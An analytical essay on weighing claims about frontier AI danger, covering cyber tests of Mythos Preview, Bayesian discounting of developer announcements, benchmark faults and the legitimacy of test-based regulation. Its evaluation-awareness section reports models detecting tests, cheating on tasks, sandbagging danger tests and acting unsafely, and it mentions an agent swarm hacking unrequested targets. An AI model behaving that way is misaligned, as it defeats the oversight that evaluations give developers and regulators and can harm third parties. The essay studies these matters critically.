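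Two of these arguments are weaker than they look. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so two models that both score near the top may differ a lot in ability but little in score. The comparison with small, downloadable models came from an experiment in which AISLE, a security start-up, gave those models a much easier task than Mythos Preview, which had to search whole programs. As a reader pointed out beneath Newport's article, AISLE had given each small model the piece of code containing the flaw, often with a hint. AISLE replies that a well-designed system would narrow down the search anyway, but its experiment didn't test that step.

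Marcus's point about sandboxing holds for the Firefox figures. Carlini and colleagues also described a separate browser attack that chained four flaws and did escape the sandbox, though readers could not verify this at the time.

### What outside testers found

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, sells no AI and chose its own tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, and that no model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

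The institute also built a simulated company network and asked models to take it over, a task that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no one defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and couldn't say whether a well-defended network would withstand an attack. This supports Anthropic's claim about the improvement and Marcus's about the immediate threat, at least for organisations with competent security.

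A month after the announcement, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version took over the simulated company in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The institute had also shortened its estimate of how long AI's cyber abilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

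The results were less impressive for curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it, and Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw "no evidence" that it did better than the tools he had used before. But new flaws in curl were unusually hard to find. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the preceding months, according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*. If those tools had left few flaws behind, even a much better one would find little.

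In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI also found that some people had judged the two models equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

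The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the companies may have just searched much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage in this work probably lay in ranking flaws by importance and raising fewer false alarms. Cloudflare and the curl maintainers both remarked on the low number of false alarms, although the curl scan produced four.

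Anthropic's April announcement combined a claim about exploits, which outsiders largely confirmed, with a claim about a leap in finding flaws, which remained unproven. "Hype" fits the second claim better, but readers could not have told from the announcement alone which claim was better supported.

### How much to discount an interested claim

Newport concluded from the affair that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. A simple calculation helps show when that advice is right.

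Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into a company network unaided, and then its developer announces that it can. Suppose also that the developer likes publicity, and would make this announcement 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the ability and 800 lack it. The developer announces the ability for 180 of the 200 and for 480 of the 800. Only 180 of these 660 announcements are true, so the announcement should raise the person's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

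If 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, an independent tester who reports it in 90% of the models that have it and 10% of those that lack it would make 180 true reports and 80 false ones. Such a report raises the probability that a model has the ability from 20% to 69%. The tester and the developer are equally likely to report a real danger, but they differ in how often they report one that doesn't exist.

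The general rule, which is Bayes' theorem in its odds form, is

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if true ÷ chance of the report if false).

For the developer the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and for the tester it is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Newport's advice in effect assumes that the developer's ratio is close to 1, which would mean its announcement provides almost no information. A motive to exaggerate moves the ratio towards 1, but the announcement still can't make the claim less likely unless the developer announces false dangers more readily than real ones. The objection that "they would say that anyway" therefore justifies waiting for better evidence but doesn't show that the model is harmless.

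AI companies can also gain by understating a danger. Admitting one may oblige them to add safeguards, delay a release or face lawsuits, and it may alarm customers. Consider a developer that would admit to the ability only half the time if the model had it, and 5% of the time, through excess caution or error, if the model lacked it. An admission from that company is worth slightly more than the independent tester's report:

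| Who reports the ability | Reports it if the model has it | Reports it if the model lacks it | Probability after the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer that gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Independent tester | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Developer that gains from reassurance | 50% | 5% | 71% |

When the reassurance-seeking developer reports that the model lacks the ability, the probability that the model has it falls only from 20% to 12%, whereas the same report from the tester would lower it to 3%. People who dismiss AI companies' warnings because they distrust the companies ought to distrust their reassurances as well.

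The percentages are invented, and no one knows the real ones for Anthropic or OpenAI. It can even be hard to tell whether a company gains or loses by issuing a warning. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview off the market, which makes its warning more credible, but it also gained worldwide attention and, as Khlaaf said, a reputation for caution. In the 2025 bioweapons planning trial, by contrast, Anthropic said that it couldn't rule out the danger, and this mostly brought it extra costs.

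### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The argument about motives intensified on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. He says that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems now help to build their successors. He also says that in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, agreeing on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and seeking a wider agreement with authoritarian governments.

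No outside tester can check a forecast like this the way the AI Security Institute checked Mythos Preview, so readers have to judge Amodei's reasons and, to some extent, his trustworthiness. Some of what he wrote went against his company's interest, such as his admission that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He also wrote that Anthropic's warnings had long drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

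Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both endorsed the essay. Donald Trump rejected the call the next day. Speaking to reporters in Ireland, he blamed unnamed negative forces for hyping things that would never happen and said he wanted the United States to keep its lead, according to 凤凰网's *万斯谈美国AI新动向* (2026), a report from the broadcaster Phoenix's Chinese news site. His reassurance warrants skepticism too, since a president who has staked his AI policy on winning a race has reasons to downplay the case for slowing down.

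Vice President JD Vance was more careful. He accepted that AI carries risks but found it "a little bit weird" that so many companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and compared their appeals to a Trojan horse. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he didn't explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain. Without that explanation, his suspicion is too vague to check.

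Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei believes what he says, but argues that the belief "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". His reasoning is that Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public while telling investors of a $30 trillion market, and Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic by making its competitors adopt testing practices it already has. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) likewise rejects both Trump's position and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

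In October, Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, revived the claim that warnings about dangerous AI are advertising. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned publicly, writing that people in the industry sincerely believed AI could kill everyone and that this was "not a marketing stunt". *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that a warning can be true and still sell. OpenAI and Anthropic were both aiming for stock-market listings worth a trillion dollars, and investors who pay that much expect the most powerful technology in history. Serazio considers the warnings part of the pitch, "intentional or not".

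Those last words make Serazio's argument hard to rebut, but they also limit what it proves. If a sincere and accurate warning would help sales just as much, then the fact that a warning helps sales is no evidence against it. But when Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, he found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The advertisers evidently think that helpfulness sells better to consumers than warnings of danger, although investors may respond differently.

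The blogger Scott Alexander answered all three charges on October 15 in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), beginning with experts who have nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Few people would risk that much money to warn of a danger they didn't believe in, so his warning is good evidence that he is sincere, though weaker evidence that he is right.

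Alexander then shows that Amodei's worries are older than his company. Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence at length in 2013, when he had no job in technology. In a 2017 interview, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke of a possible arms race between AI developers and said he hoped they could be made to cooperate, which is close to what he proposed in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise dates his work on AI's risks to 2016. The debate and the interview are strong evidence against the idea that he invented the danger to help a share sale. Alexander also argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and the hostile reception in Washington gives that some support.

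Alexander's evidence is strongest against people who think the warnings are insincere. It is weaker against Serazio, who says intentions don't matter, and has almost no force against Karpf, who concedes Amodei is sincere. The evidence also concerns AI's long-term danger in general, such as professors' fear of extinction, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether Mythos Preview is better than older tools at finding flaws in curl.

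We can assess the charge of regulatory capture without knowing Amodei's motives, because a rule's effect on competitors depends on what it requires. The main duties in SB 53 fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they cost a start-up little. A limit on the pace of progress, however, might keep the leading companies in the lead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company trying to catch up with Anthropic would have good reason to oppose such a limit, even if it fully agreed with his warning.

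## How well do benchmarks and danger tests measure what they are said to measure?

AI tests have serious faults, so even an honest company that runs a popular test in the usual way can publish a misleading number. Some faults make a model look more capable than it is, while others hide abilities it has. Someone who learns only that a test is flawed therefore can't tell whether the danger is smaller or greater than the company reported.

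### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A driving test held entirely in a car park has little construct validity, because passing it is almost no evidence of how someone drives in traffic.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 studies for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It describes a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray images very accurately. Most of the collapsed lungs in its training images had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and the model had learned to spot the drain. Its performance fell by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Doctors need the diagnosis before they insert the drain, so the original score was weak evidence of how useful the model would be in a hospital.

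*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without those, nobody can tell whether a two-point lead is real or due to chance. The review covered papers from leading conferences, so it missed tests that companies built and published themselves, including many danger tests.

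Another way to check validity is to see whether tests of the same thing rank models in the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and some pairs didn't agree at all.

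One of the safety benchmarks was BBQ, which is often the only test of social bias that companies report. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ's accuracy score matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests, so a company could make its model look fairer just by improving its reasoning. They caution that safety tests may agree weakly because a word like "bias" covers several different things and each test measures one of them well.

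Poor construct validity can make a score too high or too low. Anthropic's bioweapons trial graded written plans. A model that improves a plan may be little help with lab problems such as dying cell cultures, or it may help more with those than with the plan. For ordinary office work, high scores seem to overstate what models can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two of them lead its index of AI capabilities.

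Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that measuring an ability always involves inference, because a score is evidence of the ability only if one already has a theory of what it involves. For example, a test of whether a model could help a novice make a weapon needs a theory of what stops novices now. If the obstacle is manual skill, a virology quiz will not test it.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved problems in the easy category that were added before September 5, 2021, but none of those added later. Programming ability wouldn't depend on when a problem was added, so GPT-4 had probably memorised the older answers.

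Developers gather training text from the web in bulk, so it can include test questions without anyone intending it. They seldom publish checks for this. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which only 9 of 30 models came with a report on how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

Contamination makes scores too high. In a danger test it would tend to cause false alarms, since a model that has memorised the answers to a hacking puzzle may be helpless against a new one. (The exception is a test of dangerous knowledge. If a model has memorised how to make a nerve agent, it doesn't matter much that it learned this from the answer key.)

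### Selective reporting

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and companies like to advertise their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tried 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

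To test how much luck could affect a model's score, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the 17-point gap, but a company that could choose which score to publish would choose the higher one.

The advantage grows with the number of tries. Each score is the model's true strength plus some luck, so the highest score tends to come from a version that got lucky. If the margins are the usual 95% ones, the luck has a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true strength. Meta's versions presumably differed, so Meta would also have gained from choosing a better model. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has a stake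 in the complaint because its models are on the same leaderboard, but that doesn't affect the statistical argument.

Selective reporting makes leaderboard scores too high because developers want to rank highly. It could make danger test scores too low, because a developer that hoped to avoid expensive safeguards could run the test several times and report the lowest score.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019, became saturated in less than two years. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that models beat the human score within 18 months.

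Esposito and Zhang describe the process with a simple formula for how much one question helps to tell the best models apart:

usefulness = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the ability of the best models, and z is the extent, from 0 to 1, to which the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is largest when θ equals c, so a question is most useful when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. It becomes useless once it has fully leaked. As models improve, c rises and the old questions become less useful, even if nobody cheats.

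Once a model passes everything on a test, the test can't measure further improvement. If it is a danger test, it also can't provide reassurance. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it fails a hard test, but a test the model passes completely doesn't support that argument and can't measure how far the model has gone beyond the threshold.

### Whether public benchmarks cover the dangers

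In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked whether well-known benchmarks test for the dangers in the EU's Code of Practice. They chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in all, including MMLU, BBQ and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. They took 13 capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and nine tendencies, such as making things up, from the Code. Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand. The researchers then tested three AI models against the experts' labels and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the experts most, to label all the questions.

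More than 100,000 questions were about models making things up, and about 56,000 were about discrimination. Only 31 were about cyberattacks, and 17 were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

The totals are less reliable than they look. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions for MMLU, whose test set has only about 16,000, so they seem to have included the practice questions that come with it. The labelling was also generous, since any factual question counted as a test of making things up if a wrong answer would be a false statement. But neither problem affects the counts of zero.

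This criticism mostly doesn't apply to purpose-built danger tests, because Prandi and colleagues didn't examine them. Their survey of company reports shows OpenAI and Anthropic using biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but these aren't among the six. They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised tests, often confidential ones, and reply that secret tests do nothing for public accountability. That is a fair complaint about secrecy, but it doesn't show a lack of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate assessments of biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. *Bench-2-CoP* does establish that a company couldn't meet the Code just by reporting scores on the usual benchmarks, because it would overlook dangers that those benchmarks don't test for.

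### Weak elicitation and broken tasks

A danger test measures both the model and the effort testers put into drawing out its abilities. In early 2025, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation group METR, and got a score of 0.24. METR had already scored 0.51 on the same tasks with the model's predecessor. Anthropic warned that the scores weren't directly comparable, but the most likely explanation for the older model's higher score is that Anthropic hadn't drawn out everything the newer one could do.

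A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it is allowed. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its AI research test, based on a single attempt. When it later allowed for several attempts, the same model scored about 0.72. Allowing several attempts is fairer when testing for a threat like searching for software flaws, because an attacker can try again. A single attempt may be fairer if one failure would set off an alarm.

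Weak elicitation makes scores too low, so testers miss dangers. Badly built tasks can make scores too high. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time.

### Thresholds without stated reasons

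A reader can't judge a company's decision about a model without knowing where the threshold is and why the company put it there. Anthropic at least published the rough estimate behind the limits of 2.8 and 5 for its bioweapons trial. The big companies' 2025 reports included nothing comparable for most of their danger tests.

That spring, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model had equalled or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests and done well on the fourth. OpenAI didn't say what results would have led it to conclude that o3 could already give such help. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area and published results from six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison. In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged that its models didn't do well enough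 on professional-level hacking puzzles to be dangerous, even though its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them.

The companies may have had good reasons that they didn't publish, but the published results don't support their conclusions. Because the scores were high and the conclusions were reassuring, any error hidden by a missing threshold was probably a missed danger rather than a false alarm.

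### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), produced with researchers from the AI Security Institute, measures how good models are at this. The team showed 12 models 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange seemed spontaneous or planned. They calculated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The models scored between 76% and 89%, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of the three big American companies did better than that company's older ones. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is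 evaluating them.

Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise a test when asked. Unprompted, a model might never consider whether it is being tested, or might consider it and behave the same anyway. If its behaviour changes, the test result can be wrong in either direction. The model may behave well because it expects to be graded, which hides danger, or badly because it thinks nothing in the simulation is real, which causes a false alarm.

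A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort tests of ability too. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and got around the test instead of doing the research. Such cheating raises a model's score, but a model could also fail on purpose. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on danger tests. Both did so while maintaining their scores on harmless tests.

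The evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and in 39% when it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the most obviously dangerous scenes also look most like tests. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" answer, but decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid and poured it.

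An experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises other experiments, in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

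Anthropic now publishes figures on how often its models' awareness of being tested affects their choices. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for cases where the model privately treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. This happened in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers know that the audit is unreliable but can't correct for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model it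 was testing seemed to recognise the test.

### Which way the errors point

Each fault gives a reason to doubt some results more than others.

| Fault | Usual effect on a danger test | Result that it casts doubt on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination | Score too high | "The model is dangerous" |
| Tasks that a model can pass without the ability | Score too high | "The model is dangerous" |
| Weak elicitation | Score too low | "The model is safe" |
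| Saturation | Improvement doesn't show | "It is no more dangerous than the last one" |
| No test for a danger | No score | "The model is safe" |
| Evaluation awareness | Either, but good behaviour is the main worry | Mostly "the model is safe" |
| Selective reporting | Whichever the company prefers | Whichever result suits the company |
| Poor construct validity | Either | Both |

AI tests can understate a model's abilities as well as exaggerate them. Sceptics who say that all AI tests exaggerate are thinking mainly of leaderboards and of contamination, where test answers leak into a model's training data. Suppose a company has promised to add safeguards if a model solves half the tasks in a hacking test. The model could solve 60% with good tools, but weak elicitation, meaning a test setup that doesn't bring out its full ability, lowers its score to 35%. Leaked answers then raise the score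 to 45%, and the company clears the model. A sceptic who knows about the leaked answers but not the weak elicitation would mark the 45% down, moving further from the true figure of 60%.

### What flawed tests can still show

None of these critics says that tests are worthless. Esposito and Zhang argue that an ageing benchmark becomes less precise rather than useless, and Caban writes that agent tests are less valid than people assume but still worth running. Desai and colleagues say they want to strengthen safety testing, and they found that benchmarks of ability rank models in much the same order even when different people wrote them. Such scores can show that a new model is generally more capable than an old one, but they are much weaker evidence that it has a particular dangerous skill.

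A tester usually learns more from a model's success than from its failure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can break into a company network. A test with weak elicitation might bring out the ability in only half of the models that have it, and wrongly credit 2% of those that don't. If the model succeeds, the chance that it has the ability rises from 20% to 86%. If it fails, the chance falls only to 11%. These percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any test that often misses an ability and rarely detects one that isn't there. When Mythos Preview took over the AI Security Institute's simulated company, weak elicitation was no reason to doubt the result, as it would have been if the model had failed.

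Testers have answered some of the criticisms since 2025. Carlini and colleagues avoided contamination by having Mythos Preview look for unknown software flaws. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* separates the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether a model has reached a threshold from those that are merely informative. Readers can therefore see which results count, but they also need to know why a given score is low enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and a forecast of misbehaviour that OpenAI made by simulating the model's use on its own staff's coding work. A test built from real work should be harder for a model to recognise as a test.

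Evaluation awareness remains the hardest fault to fix. Test designers can at least use *EvalDetectBench* to check how easily models recognise a test before relying on that test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it noticed a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it on a private model only if the developer gives them access.

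## What makes a rule based on expert tests legitimate?

A law that imposes duties based on a test result gives power to whoever designs and runs the test. Dangerous-capability evaluations can overstate or understate what a model can do, and few people can tell when they have. Anyone subject to such a law may fairly ask why it deserves to be obeyed, which political theorists treat as a question about legitimacy.

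A rule or authority has descriptive legitimacy if people accept it as rightful, and normative legitimacy if it deserves that acceptance. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in the descriptive sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) compares several accounts of what makes a rule or authority deserve acceptance. The philosopher John Rawls thought a theory of legitimacy should mainly explain when a state may rightfully use force, and that legitimate institutions could still be unjust.

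Distrust is direct evidence about descriptive legitimacy, but its effect depends on what the rule does. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and also want independent standards for those companies, so distrust of a developer can make people more willing to accept a rule that restrains it. It should also make them less willing to accept a rule that lets the developer approve its own model.

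Distrust is much weaker evidence about normative legitimacy, because people can doubt a sound test. The political theorist David Beetham connected the two meanings of legitimacy by arguing that power is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs, which is different from their believing that it is legitimate. On this view, someone who thinks that companies shouldn't evaluate themselves has grounds to object to California's SB 53, even if she has never heard of the law.

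### Consent, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, asks what could give people a moral duty to obey a collective decision they dislike. He finds two answers in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. "Input" legitimacy comes from consent and representation, since people have reason to obey laws that express their own preferences. "Output" legitimacy comes from results, since people also have reason to obey a government that solves problems they can't solve individually, through markets, or by voluntary cooperation.

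Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that takes over a simulated company network in at least half of ten attempts. The law would not have applied to the first version of Claude Mythos Preview that the AI Security Institute tested, which succeeded three times, but it would have applied to the version the institute tested a month later, which succeeded six times.

If an elected legislature passed this rule, the rule has input legitimacy in the ordinary sense. Scharpf points out that majority rule also needs some assurance that the majority cares about the welfare of the people it outvotes. He adds that a decision can affect people who had no vote, giving the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France. Similarly, a hacker could use a model released in California to attack a hospital in Kenya, where people had no vote on California's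 thresholds.

The rule has output legitimacy if it prevents more harm than it causes, but this is hard to observe. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous. Scharpf also counts limits on government, including individual rights and independent courts, as part of output legitimacy. If officials used the hacking test to hold back a rival of a company they favoured, the rule would fail in this respect even if it reduced cyberattacks.

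Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on the process that turns public demands into policy. She looks for accountable decision-makers, information that citizens can get, and openness to outside groups. For the hacking rule, this means asking who built the simulated network, whether outsiders can examine the method, and whether a developer can challenge a score. The right to challenge a score is important if only because scores vary by chance. A model that succeeds half the time in the long run would still succeed fewer than five times in ten attempts about 38% of the time.

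Good results can partly make up for a lack of participation, and participation can partly make up for poor results. But Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, hold that good procedure can't make up for a lack of either. Bad procedure, however, can discredit both. A fully open test of the wrong danger would therefore not justify a rule, and a secret deal between tester and developer could discredit a rule even if it works and voters support it.

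### Regulatory science, numbers and trustworthiness

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of expert advice in American regulatory agencies, the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff distinguished ordinary research from "regulatory science", which produces the knowledge a regulator needs to make a decision. Companies and agencies do much of this work themselves, under deadlines and often without publishing it in journals. Courts and legislators scrutinise the results, as do other scientists. Dangerous-capability evaluations closely fit this description.

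One of Jasanoff's cases is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to ban it because of tumours in animal studies. The agency's scientific advisers judged the studies too weak, and the agency backed down. In 1989, after new data and an alarming television report, the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for use on food. The dispute was partly about the quality of the studies and partly about how much evidence should be enough to act, which no study could settle. She concluded that advisers can't confine themselves to pure science, and that their advice holds up best when they and the officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins.

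In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials rely heavily on numbers because their own position is weak. Officials whose judgement is distrusted need a calculation that seems to leave no room for favouritism. Porter's best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. When railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, the Corps responded with increasingly detailed rules for calculating costs and benefits. French state engineers, who had more secure authority, could rely more on their own discretion.

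Porter (1996), in *Culture of Objectivity*, calls quantification "a technology of distance", because explicit, impersonal methods suit large audiences of strangers, while unspoken know-how works best in close groups. His theory helps explain why a numerical threshold appeals to a distrusted AI company or a divided legislature. It also suggests why such a threshold can fail to persuade. Anthropic derived the limits of 2.8 and 5 for its bioweapons trial from rough guesses, although they look like the product of a fixed rule. A reader who doubts Anthropic's judgement therefore has little reason to accept them.

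In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill separates trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a fact about the person or institution. A 2007 British poll found that 90% of people generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but a patient can't use these figures to decide whether to believe a particular doctor. Trust and distrust can both be misplaced, as when investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff and some parents distrusted a sound measles vaccine. O'Neill therefore wants people to place trust well, and doesn't think more trust is always better.

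Non-experts need evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motive that they can use. O'Neill warns that more paperwork may not supply it. Hospitals give patients consent forms that many can't understand, and the signature protects the doctor without informing the patient. A system card hundreds of pages long could likewise satisfy a disclosure law without helping most readers judge the company.

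### The sceptical argument

These ideas make it possible to state the case against test-based rules precisely:

1. A rule backed by force is legitimate only if the people it binds can assess the reasons for it.
2. Most people can't assess a dangerous-capability evaluation.
3. Those who can assess one mostly have a stake in the result, so the public can't simply rely on them.
4. A rule triggered by such an evaluation is therefore not legitimate.

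Drug approval and car crash tests are useful comparisons, because both support coercive rules that most people accept and few could check.

The demand that people be able to assess the reasons for a rule themselves is too strong. American law stops patients from buying most unapproved drugs, though hardly any of them could check the statistics of a clinical trial. Someone who keeps this demand could reject drug approval too, as some libertarians do, but would then have to reject most technical regulation. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people follow the reasons that already apply to them better than working things out alone would. A patient has reason to avoid poisonous medicine but can't test the pills herself, so a competent regulator helps her avoid it.

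Another problem with the demand is that the hacking rule would bind AI developers, who understand the tests better than almost anyone. To sustain the argument, the sceptic has to extend it to everyone the rule affects, such as a researcher whose questions the new safeguards block or a hospital that a hacker might attack. This extension is reasonable, but people affected by a rule usually have a weaker claim to a full justification than people it directly coerces.

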